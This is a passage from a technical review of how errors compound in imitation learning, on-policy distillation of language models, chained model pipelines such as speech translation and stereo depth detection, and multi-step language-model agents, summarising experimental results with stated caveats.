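The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. A policy that imitates the expert must react to deviations, and any reaction it learns will make small errors grow in one of the two systems. In the error-propagation bound, the magnification factor is below 1 for the system alone, but the learned policy raises it above 1. At a factor of 1.1, an error of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

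Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system and found that sending it no commands, or random ones, produced smaller errors than any learned policy. If the system is unstable, no method that relies on demonstrations alone avoids the exponential growth in error. The proof for stable systems, however, does not cover policies that have memory, react abruptly, or have randomness that depends on the state, and it does not hold if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

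### When the model cannot represent the expert

*Misspecification* means that the policies available to the learner do not include the expert's. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to read a police officer's hand signals that a human driver understands, in which case no amount of data lets it copy the driver everywhere. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives this example, along with humanoid robots whose joints differ from a person's and robots of the same make that have worn differently. More demonstrations reduce the error from a small sample, and a better search reduces the error from imperfect optimisation, but neither reduces the error from misspecification.

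If a learner can't avoid all mistakes, it should make the least harmful ones. Demonstrations alone can't identify these, because they show only what happens when the expert acts. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore let the learner practise from chosen starting states. The expert's states are sometimes a poor choice, because the learner may be unable to reach them. For example, a humanoid may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. States reached by a policy the learner can carry out may be better starting points.

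*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how the error from misspecification, where no available model matches the expert exactly, can grow with the number of steps $H$ in a run. Suppose the best available model is at a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, measured on the distribution of complete runs. Training with the logarithmic loss may return a model whose squared distance grows like $\varepsilon^2 H$ until it reaches a ceiling. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but every objective that adds up separate losses for each step loses a factor of order $H$ in the worst case, including the objectives of methods that query the expert. For one simple class of models, the paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth altogether, under a standard cryptographic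 assumption.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids to copy experts that received the exact state of the body, while the learners received only the last three camera images. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, losses from behaviour cloning rose strongly, even after scaling for length, and losses from DAgger rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues infer that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares two separate studies rather than conditions in a controlled test.

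### Why the results are compatible

These theorems seem to disagree about how fast errors grow, but each starts from different assumptions.

| Result | Starting point | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, 2010 | A known error rate on the expert's states | Quadratic |
| DAgger, from Ross and colleagues | A known error rate on the policy's own states, and recoverable mistakes | Linear |
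| Rajaraman and colleagues | A fixed number of demonstrations, no shared parameters, no promise of recovery | Quadratic |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss, shared parameters, a deterministic expert the model can represent | None if total reward is bounded, otherwise linear |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions and a smooth, simple policy | Exponential |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | An expert the model cannot represent, and a loss summed over steps | Linear, relative to the best available model |

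For the car, the growth rate therefore depends on whether it can return from the verge, how finely it steers, and whether its cameras pick up everything the driver reacts to.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several open-loop, without taking in a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Such a system damps deviations by itself, and longer chunks give the policy fewer chances to amplify them. Robot arms are often stable in this sense because a low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs.

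A car that drifts does not return to its lane unaided, so a model learning to drive needs recordings that include small deviations and the expert's responses to them. Engineers could collect these by jolting the steering while the expert drives. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their stability conditions, adding noise of a fixed size in this way is enough, so engineers need not go back to the expert after every round of training. In one simulated running task, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as the more elaborate iterative methods.

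Chunking may also help by compensating for short memory, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. A person demonstrating a task may pause, or try an alignment several times before moving on. A policy that receives only the last two frames has too little information to determine how long the pause has lasted, and may hover indefinitely. Executing a long chunk carries it past the ambiguous moment.

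They tested this on four simulated tasks. With human demonstrations, success first rose and then fell as the robot executed more actions between observations. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, the best policies took a new observation after every action. When pauses and repeated alignments were added to the script for a furniture-assembly task, success again rose and then fell.

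On the same task, the researchers tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simple script did best with chunks of four actions, as the compounding-error explanation predicts. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length changed little. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 expert corrections, also changed it only slightly for the simple script and not noticeably for the script with pauses. Longer memory had a much larger effect. With 16 or 20 frames of history, the best policies trained on human demonstrations executed only one or two actions at a time.

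Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that long chunks still helped with a simple expert on a different task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time could explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error directly on only one task, so their results show that it can be secondary, but not that it usually is. A policy with two frames of memory is also misspecified when it copies a person with a longer memory.

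### Exposure bias in text generation

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so ordinary next-token training is behaviour cloning. During training the model continues text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) links it to DAgger and to scheduled sampling, an older remedy that exposes a model to its own outputs during training.

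The mismatch also arises in distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) restates the quadratic bound for a student trained on the teacher's text, where a gap of $\varepsilon$ per token can grow to order $\varepsilon L^2$ over $L$ tokens. Language models already train with the logarithmic loss, so Foster's result offers some protection, but only if the student can represent the teacher, which a much smaller student may not be able to do.

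*On-policy distillation* applies the idea behind DAgger. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores every token in it, and training moves the student towards the teacher's preferences on text the student actually produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration and uses this loss at each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{student}}\left[\log \pi_{student}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{teacher}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

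The loss is zero when the student and teacher agree. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before. The method uses fresh samples at each step, whereas DAgger uses a growing dataset.

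Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation raised a student's score from 55.0% to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920. Both methods train on the student's own answers, so this comparison shows the value of scoring every token more than the value of training on those answers instead of the teacher's text. The lab's own experiment did compare on-policy distillation with further training on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation took a student from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation, although the amount of computation for further training is an extrapolation.

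Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or a close variant. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that scoring longer stretches of the student's text brought diminishing gains, and *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the reliability of the teacher's guidance as central. A teacher scoring a muddled, half-finished solution may itself be outside its training distribution.

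Sometimes the expert's labels can come from existing training data, with no extra annotation. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that answers questions through a chain of searches, adding each passage it finds to the next query. A wrong passage therefore stays in every later query. The training data already list the passages needed for each question, so they supply the right next search from any point in the chain, including after a wrong retrieval.

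## What goes wrong when separate models are chained?

In a chain of separate models, one model creates unfamiliar inputs for another, much as a policy that drifts off the road creates them for itself. The two models may come from different teams, with different training data and different measures of success. A downstream model that learned from clean input may receive messier input, which is a *mismatch*. It may rely on quirks of the upstream model, so that improving the upstream model makes the downstream one worse. Engineers call this *entanglement*. The downstream model may also need a detail that the upstream model has discarded, which is *information loss*.

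### Mismatch between stages

Chen and colleagues ran oracle and cascaded tests on their four-stage pipeline for designing optical fibres. With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini at every stage, 38.0% of runs succeeded end to end in the oracle test and 21.5% in the cascaded test. With Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, the figures were 44.0% and 29.5%.

Part of this drop comes from how the score works. A run succeeds only if the first stage identifies the type of fibre and the last stage changes the design in the right direction. The oracle test supplies the type, so no run can fail by misidentifying it. The paper's other rates imply that GPT-4o-mini identified only about 29% of the fibres in the cascaded test. If the paper's definitions hold as written, the same rates imply that it chose the right direction in about 44% of cascaded runs, against 38% of oracle runs, so bad input does not seem to have harmed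 that choice.

Other scores do show harm to the later stages. In the cascaded test, GPT-4o-mini picked the right parameter to change in 32.5% of runs, down from 48.5%, and the share of proposals that passed the benchmark's physics rules fell from 78.5% to 65.5%. Scores for the two middle stages dropped by 14 and 15 points.

All of these stages received original images and used the same general-purpose model, so they lost accuracy because wrong context outweighed evidence that was still available. A stage trained only on correct upstream output could well do worse, because its training data would contain no examples of incorrect output.

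### Cascaded and direct speech translation

Speech translation allows a comparison between systems with and without a boundary between stages. A cascaded system transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, while a direct system uses one model to turn speech into translated text. If the main difficulty were transcription errors being passed on to the translation model, direct systems should perform better.

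In the broadest recent comparison, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), cascades were the most reliable systems overall. The paper compared 12 cascades, four direct speech models and six speech language models, which are large language models with an added audio encoder. The tests covered 13 language pairs and 16 benchmarks, including noisy, accented and hesitant speech. Among the speech language models, only Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni regularly came close to the best cascades and sometimes beat them.

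The table shows five of the systems. The quality scores are automatic estimates, out of 100, for clean recordings. The last column gives the relative quality loss when Chinese speakers read in their regional dialect instead of Standard Mandarin.

| System | Type | From English | Into English | Loss on Mandarin dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 92.6 | 38.9% |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 91.1 | 32.2% |
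| Seamless | Direct speech model | 88.6 | 88.3 | 31.1% |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 91.8 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 93.5 | 20.2% |

When two systems differ by two points, human judges agree with the automatic estimate about 90% of the time. In both directions, the best cascade and the best speech language model differ by less than two points on these clean recordings.

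The difference between designs is clearer on dialects, where cascades lost between 32% and 49% of their quality and speech language models lost between 14% and 28% across all the systems tested. This would be expected if a recogniser's errors on unfamiliar speech mislead a separate translator. But a small loss does not necessarily mean that a system translates dialects well. OWSM, the poorest direct model in the study, lost only 1.8%, presumably because it also translated Standard Mandarin badly. On a different set of accented English recordings, by contrast, a cascade of Seamless followed by Aya scored 91.7 and the best speech language model scored 88.5.

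The clearest evidence that errors pass from the recogniser to the translator comes from changing the recogniser and keeping the translator. On YouTube clips with background noise, the language model Aya scored 66.2 when it translated Whisper's transcripts and 36.6 when it translated Seamless's. On clean English speech, the two pairs tied.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a direct model for Tibetan dialects translated speech better than the cascades its developers compared it with, so direct systems may do better where training data are scarce. In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), a cascade of Whisper and the translation model NLLB outperformed the paper's own direct models from English to German.

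A direct model may also behave like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech language models with cascades built around the same language model, so that differences in score could not come from a better language model. Ultravox, one of the models tested, was almost indistinguishable from its matched cascade. The speech language models retained cues such as tone of voice internally but failed to use them. Papi and colleagues did not match the language models, so some of the differences they found may have little to do with the boundary.

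### How a better model can make a system worse

If the clinic buys a more accurate recogniser and retrains the extractor on its transcripts, the pipeline as a whole can still get worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls it a *self-defeating improvement* when an upstream model's test error falls but a downstream model's error rises, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) also warned that updates meant to improve a model can introduce new errors that affect downstream systems. Retraining should fix a simple mismatch between the models, so any harm that remains must have another source.

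To find it, Wu and colleagues split the downstream error into parts. Let $v$ be the upstream model, $w$ the downstream model as trained, and $R$ the expected loss on the final task. Let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to that task, $w^\dagger$ the best possible downstream model given $v$'s outputs, and $w^\dagger_H$ the best one that the developers' chosen type of model can represent. Then

$$R(w \circ v) - R(w^*) = \underbrace{R(w^\dagger \circ v) - R(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{R(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - R(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(w \circ v) - R(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

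where $w \circ v$ means that $w$ works from $v$'s output. The equation holds automatically, since the middle terms cancel. It is useful because an upstream update that looks like an improvement can raise any of the three parts.

The upstream error rises if the new recogniser gets more words right overall but more numbers wrong. The recogniser's test counts every word equally, but the extractor needs the dose. The approximation error rises if the new outputs are closer to the truth but the downstream model would need a more complicated rule than it can represent. In an example from the paper, an improved upstream model places points nearer their true positions, but a straight line then separates the two classes less well. The estimation error rises if the downstream model could represent the right rule but has too few examples to learn it.

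A pipeline with two upstream models can also fail through what Wu and colleagues call upstream compatibility error. Suppose the extractor receives transcripts from two recognisers, one of which is worse overall but better with rare accents. If engineers replace the weaker recogniser with a copy of the other, the replacement is more accurate on average, but the extractor loses its only good source for those accents.

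#### The experiment with cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates each point's *disparity*, or how far it shifts from one picture to the other. A fixed formula turns disparity into depth. Separate downstream models then look for cars and for pedestrians in the resulting three-dimensional scene.

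The baseline upstream model was trained to minimise depth error, and its replacement was trained to minimise disparity error. Both were tested on disparity, and the replacement had the lower error, at 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers trained two kinds of detector on each model's output. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a detection score where higher is better, and the last column shows their scores with perfect disparities.

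| Detector | Baseline | Improved upstream model | Perfect upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse, although perfect disparities would have raised all four by at least 19 points. The fourth held steady on this metric but lost about two points when the researchers scored positions as seen from above.

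For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. With a constant of 400, a disparity that is too small by 1 makes an object at 10 metres appear about 0.3 metres too far away, and one at 40 metres about 4.4 metres too far. The replacement model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

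That explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the replacement upstream model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the replacement helped both detectors, raising Point-RCNN from 30.5 to 34.2 and the other from 44.1 to 46.1. The system with Point-RCNN hardly gained overall, since 34.2 only matches the score of the original combination.

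The losses for cars are about one point, and the results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of them. The seven-point loss for pedestrians, which reversed when the researchers removed its suspected cause, is stronger evidence.

### Information that an upstream stage discards

The upstream error in the equation sets a minimum error that no downstream model can reduce. Suppose the speaker said "fifteen" in one in five of the transcripts where the recogniser wrote "fifty", and nothing else in the text separates the two cases. An extractor that always writes 50 is wrong on 20% of these transcripts, and more training data or a larger model would not help because the transcripts are identical. This loss is separate from the error magnification that the propagation bound describes, and it can occur even if every later stage is perfect.

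A change in the world can cause such a loss even when the upstream stage stays the same. Zhan and colleagues point out that the same processing can keep two states distinct under familiar conditions and merge them under new ones. The recogniser may have reliably separated "fifteen" from "fifty" for every accent in its training data, but transcribe both as the same word in a new accent. When the pipeline starts to fail, it is hard to tell whether the downstream model is fragile or the upstream stage has stopped passing on the necessary information.

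Later stages can sometimes recover lost information from another source. For example, if two doses are possible, the rest of the sentence or general knowledge may rule one out. Re-grounding is the most direct remedy because it gives later stages the original input, and researchers can vary it in experiments.

### An experiment with a planted mistake

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, did this with arithmetic word problems. *Re-derivability* is their term for how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem. The same language model runs all four stages of their pipeline, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the result, and format the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's message.

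In every faulty run, the researchers added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output. They gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage. Each condition used the same 120 problems from the GSM-Hard benchmark and had a matching control without the fault. The four models were Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, with extended reasoning switched off.

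The table shows the percentage of problems each arrangement solved. "Re-grounded" means all three later stages received the problem, and "one call" means the model solved it in a single step. The figures with the fault are calculated from the paper's ratios.

| Model | One call | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Re-grounded, no fault | Re-grounded, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
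| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Re-grounding raised accuracy under the fault by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points across all four models. In a partial rerun on Qwen3-14B, results changed on at most four of the 120 problems in each condition, so run-to-run variation cannot explain gains this large.

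Most of the benefit came from the stage next to the fault. On Qwen3-14B, giving the problem to that stage alone raised accuracy from 21% to 53%, using about 60 extra tokens per problem in a pipeline that used about 918. Bu and colleagues report no benefit from also giving the problem to later stages, because they compare each condition with the same pipeline without the fault, which also improved. In plain accuracy, giving the problem to a second stage added another seven points, and giving it to a third added none.

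#### Was it the content that helped?

Bu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt helps regardless of its content by replacing some or all of the problem's words with blanks, which kept the number of words the same. They divided accuracy under the fault by the accuracy of the fully re-grounded, fault-free pipeline. On Qwen3-14B, this ratio was 0.22 with every word blanked and 0.69 with every word visible. The ratio rose similarly on the other three models, and it never fell on any model as more words became visible. The fully blanked and fully visible prompts differed in length by at most 10%, and on Phi-4 the blanked prompt was longer.

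Giving later stages more of the pipeline's own work does not substitute for giving them the original problem. In another version of the experiment, each stage received the messages of all earlier stages. When every later stage also had the problem, this extra history made no detectable difference on three models and lowered accuracy on Llama. The history, after all, contained the planted mistake. A checking stage without the problem was no better. On both Qwen models it changed no answer's correctness, whereas a checker that received the problem solved about 60 percentage points more of the faulty runs.

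A stage that is given the problem itself may still use the faulty message that comes with it. Replacing that message with meaningless filler of the same length raised the re-grounded pipeline's score by 24 points on Phi-4 but lowered it by 19 points on Qwen3-14B, so the faulty message still contained something useful for Qwen3-14B.

#### Repairing the fault or repairing the pipeline?

On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and by 30 points without it, and Bu and colleagues could not distinguish the two gains statistically. That model's strict pipeline was therefore losing information even without the fault. On Phi-4, re-grounding helped only when the fault was present and slightly lowered accuracy otherwise. Llama's strict pipeline solved so few problems that the fault did not detectably lower its accuracy, so its results show the damage from splitting the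 task but provide little evidence about recovery from a fault.

Without any fault, a single direct call beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models, by 12.5 to 31.7 points. On the fourth, Phi-4, the pipeline led by 5.8 points, which could be chance. Re-grounding all three later stages brought the pipeline roughly level with the single call on every model except Llama, where it remained 13 points behind. A simpler pipeline with three stages instead of four also roughly matched the single call, so the penalty depends heavily on how engineers divide the work.

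These results support the claim that access to the problem aids recovery, but under narrow conditions. The main tests used one family of tasks, small open models and one artificial fault, always in the same place. In exploratory runs on other kinds of reasoning, the fault barely hurt performance on tasks with yes-or-no answers. The strict pipeline is also an extreme case, since Bu and colleagues know of no widely used agent framework that restricts stages to the previous message by default. They also fixed their analysis plan after seeing the accuracy curves for all four models, so their significance tests confirm a direction they already knew. They do not call the plan a preregistration.

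### What practitioners report from deployment

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the fault and its location. Evidence from working systems is less controlled, but it suggests that mismatch is common and slow to appear. Sambasivan et al. interviewed machine-learning practitioners in several countries working on high-stakes applications such as cancer detection, landslide detection and loan allocation. The practitioners reported delayed data problems, known as data cascades, and one of the most common causes was training a model on clean data and then using it in a noisy setting.

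Developers collected training data in-house under controlled conditions, but the live system produced images with fingerprints, dust, shadows or pen marks. Rain and wind moved the sensors. One developer reported that a small drop of oil or water could affect the data for a cancer-prediction model. Such problems took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system had gone into use. According to the interviews, there were few clear indicators or tools for detecting them earlier.

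These accounts are limited evidence about pipelines because they rest on what practitioners noticed, remembered and chose to report. A team may blame dust for a failure that had another cause, and nobody reran the system with clean data to check. The interviewees came from high-stakes fields, often ones without ready-made datasets, so we can't infer from the results how often cascades occur in AI projects generally. Most of the examples begin with an external shift, so they show how bad input can enter a system unnoticed, but they don't measure how much damage it does at each later stage.

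### The costs of joint training

*Joint training* adjusts several stages together to reduce the error in the final output. The recogniser could then learn that a wrong dose matters more than a missing comma, which it would not learn from a separate test of word accuracy. Joint training addresses the kind of upstream error that harmed the car detectors.

Training chained models together is often impractical. Wu and colleagues list several obstacles in large systems. A cloud provider may own one of the models and not allow changes. Teams may retrain some models every few hours and others rarely. Some models contain yes-or-no branches, and backpropagation, the usual training method, cannot pass corrections through them. A single upstream model may also serve hundreds of downstream models with conflicting requirements. In their experiment, the car detector required accurate depth far away, while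 the pedestrian test concerned nearby people, so a depth model trained for both would have to compromise.

Joint training also needs examples that pair the first input with the final answer. For direct speech translation, these are recordings paired with translations, and Papi and colleagues describe large datasets of this kind as scarce. In a cascade, the recogniser can be trained on transcribed speech and the translator on translated text, which are both far more plentiful. Self-supervised speech models reduce the need for paired examples but do not remove it.

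Synthetic examples are one way to fill the gap. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) used a translation pipeline to make pseudo-labels for speech, then trained models either to translate directly or to write a transcript first. Direct translation improved more steadily than the transcript-first approach as the pseudo-labelled data grew. But the pseudo-labels come from a machine translator, so its mistakes become training targets for the direct model, and errors that joint training was supposed to prevent can return.

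Merging the stages into one model also makes the system harder to inspect. When the stages are separate, a person can read the transcript between them, correct it and use it in an oracle test. Engineers can also replace one part and compare the results. Papi and colleagues did this and traced most of the gender bias in one system to its translator. With Whisper as the recogniser and Gemma3 as the translator, accuracy on the gender of people mentioned in a sentence was 26% lower for women than for men. When Tower+ replaced Gemma3, accuracy was 4% higher for women.

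Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, measure how much each step of an image-classification pipeline contributes to the final error. For each step, they try every candidate algorithm in turn and optimise the rest of the pipeline around it. The step's contribution is the average of the resulting errors minus the lowest error the whole pipeline can reach. If three candidates for a step led to final errors of 10%, 14% and 18%, and 10% was the best overall, that step's contribution would be four percentage points. This shows how much the choice of algorithm at that step matters, which helps engineers decide where to spend effort.

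None of this is possible in the same way when one network does everything. Zhan and colleagues point out that when scientific models are trained on raw measurements, processing that used to be a separate, documented step becomes part of the model's parameters, where researchers find it harder to examine, vary or validate. Monitors placed inside a stage can restore some visibility.

### When splitting a task still pays

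Bu and colleagues advise against a pipeline when one call can do the job, but the problems they used were short enough to solve in a single call. They accept that a team may need separate stages for tools, budgets or policies that a single call cannot handle.

Dividing the task helped on the fibre benchmark. GPT-4o-mini chose the right parameter 11.0% of the time when asked for a design in a single call, and 32.5% of the time in the cascaded pipeline, despite upstream errors. Qwen-VL-Max improved from 36.0% to 47.5%. The pipeline did better even though the single-call prompt named the type of fibre, which the pipeline had to work out from a picture. Chen and colleagues credit the explicit identification step that precedes any design decision. Their pipeline also gave every stage original evidence, unlike the strict arithmetic pipeline. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate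 that as the reason, but both support giving later stages the source material.

For speech, the choice between a cascade and a single model depends on whether the transcript contains everything the task requires. When it does, as in extracting a drug name and a dose, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* concludes that a cascade's lower cost, robustness and replaceable parts may outweigh the elegance of a single model. When the answer depends on how someone spoke, the transcript omits information the task needs. A single model can keep that information, but developers must train the model to use it.

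## How do mistakes spread when a language model works through many steps?

A language-model agent works from a transcript of its own earlier outputs, so if it writes a wrong figure at step 10, that figure is still in its input at step 11, and perhaps at step 100. Later steps may carry the error forward even if they work correctly, as the extractor did when it copied "fifty". The mistake may also make the model less accurate at steps that don't depend on the figure.

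### A running sum over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the second kind of harm with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that listed a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total was 40 and the next word's number was −15, the correct answer was 25.

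The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn, about half the runs would still have no mistakes after 15 turns, so the model must have done worse on later turns than on the first. Larger models stayed above 50% for more turns.

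Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, even though the scoring did not count old mistakes again. A turn was correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. For example, a model that had reported 50 instead of 40 and then had to add −15 would get credit for answering 35.

### Self-conditioning

Later turns follow a longer conversation that contains more mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that all of them were correct in one version of the history and a chosen share were wrong in others. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, where the history was equally long in every version.

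Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes.

Using a larger model solved the problem of length but not the problem of earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as wrong answers were added to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which is also how they pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After a transcript full of wrong sums, the most likely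 continuation may be another wrong sum, and larger models are better at finding likely continuations. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the models tested. These were Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue earlier patterns, because it rewards success at the task. They also suggest that the models may treat each turn more independently because the conversation leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns. When the researchers inspected the reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

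Another test supports the second reason. Gemma3-12B, a model without a thinking mode, stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its input. Removing older turns suits the running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent halfway through a software project could lose important information if its input left out the early steps.

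Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse as the share of wrong answers rose. When told to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. The evidence that reasoning cures self-conditioning therefore comes from one family of models on one task.

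Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on the benchmark GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because they searched the notes for agents that kept repeating mistakes, which can have other causes.

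### Errors in real agent runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal (which the paper calls computer use) or analysed biological data. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A step counted as wrong if it was a bad decision given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software and computer use, the data also include a label for every step. The TRAVERSE benchmark consists of 1,423 of these runs.

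In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Suppose that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right. Let $a$ be the error rate after a correct step and $c$ the rate after a wrong one. In the long run, the share of wrong steps $w$ satisfies

$$w = a(1-w) + cw, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{a}{1-c+a}$$

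The table compares what this simple model implies with the counts that Rahman and colleagues report for the same runs.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps wrong, implied | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps wrong, actual | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a streak of wrong steps, implied | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Runs of average length with a mistake, implied | 60% | 82% |
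| Runs with a mistake, actual | 46% | 45% |

Errors cluster, but most steps are correct. A wrong step is followed by a correct one 60% of the time in software and 42% of the time in computer use, so most streaks of errors are short.

The equation for the share of wrong steps holds almost exactly for any set of labels, because every wrong step after the first follows either a correct step or a wrong one, so the close match does not confirm the model. The number of runs with a mistake is a better test. The model predicts that 82% of computer-use runs of average length would contain a mistake, but only 45% of the actual runs did. Variation in run length explains some of this gap, though probably not all of it. The mistakes seem to be concentrated in fewer runs than the model predicts.

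Variation in task difficulty would make errors cluster even if no mistake caused another. Suppose that half of all runs are on easy tasks, where every step is correct, and half are on hard tasks, where each step has a 20% chance of being wrong whatever came before. A wrong step occurs only in a hard run, so the next step is wrong 20% of the time. After a correct step, the run is more likely to be easy, so the next step is wrong only 9% of the time. Differences between the agents' models could have the same effect.

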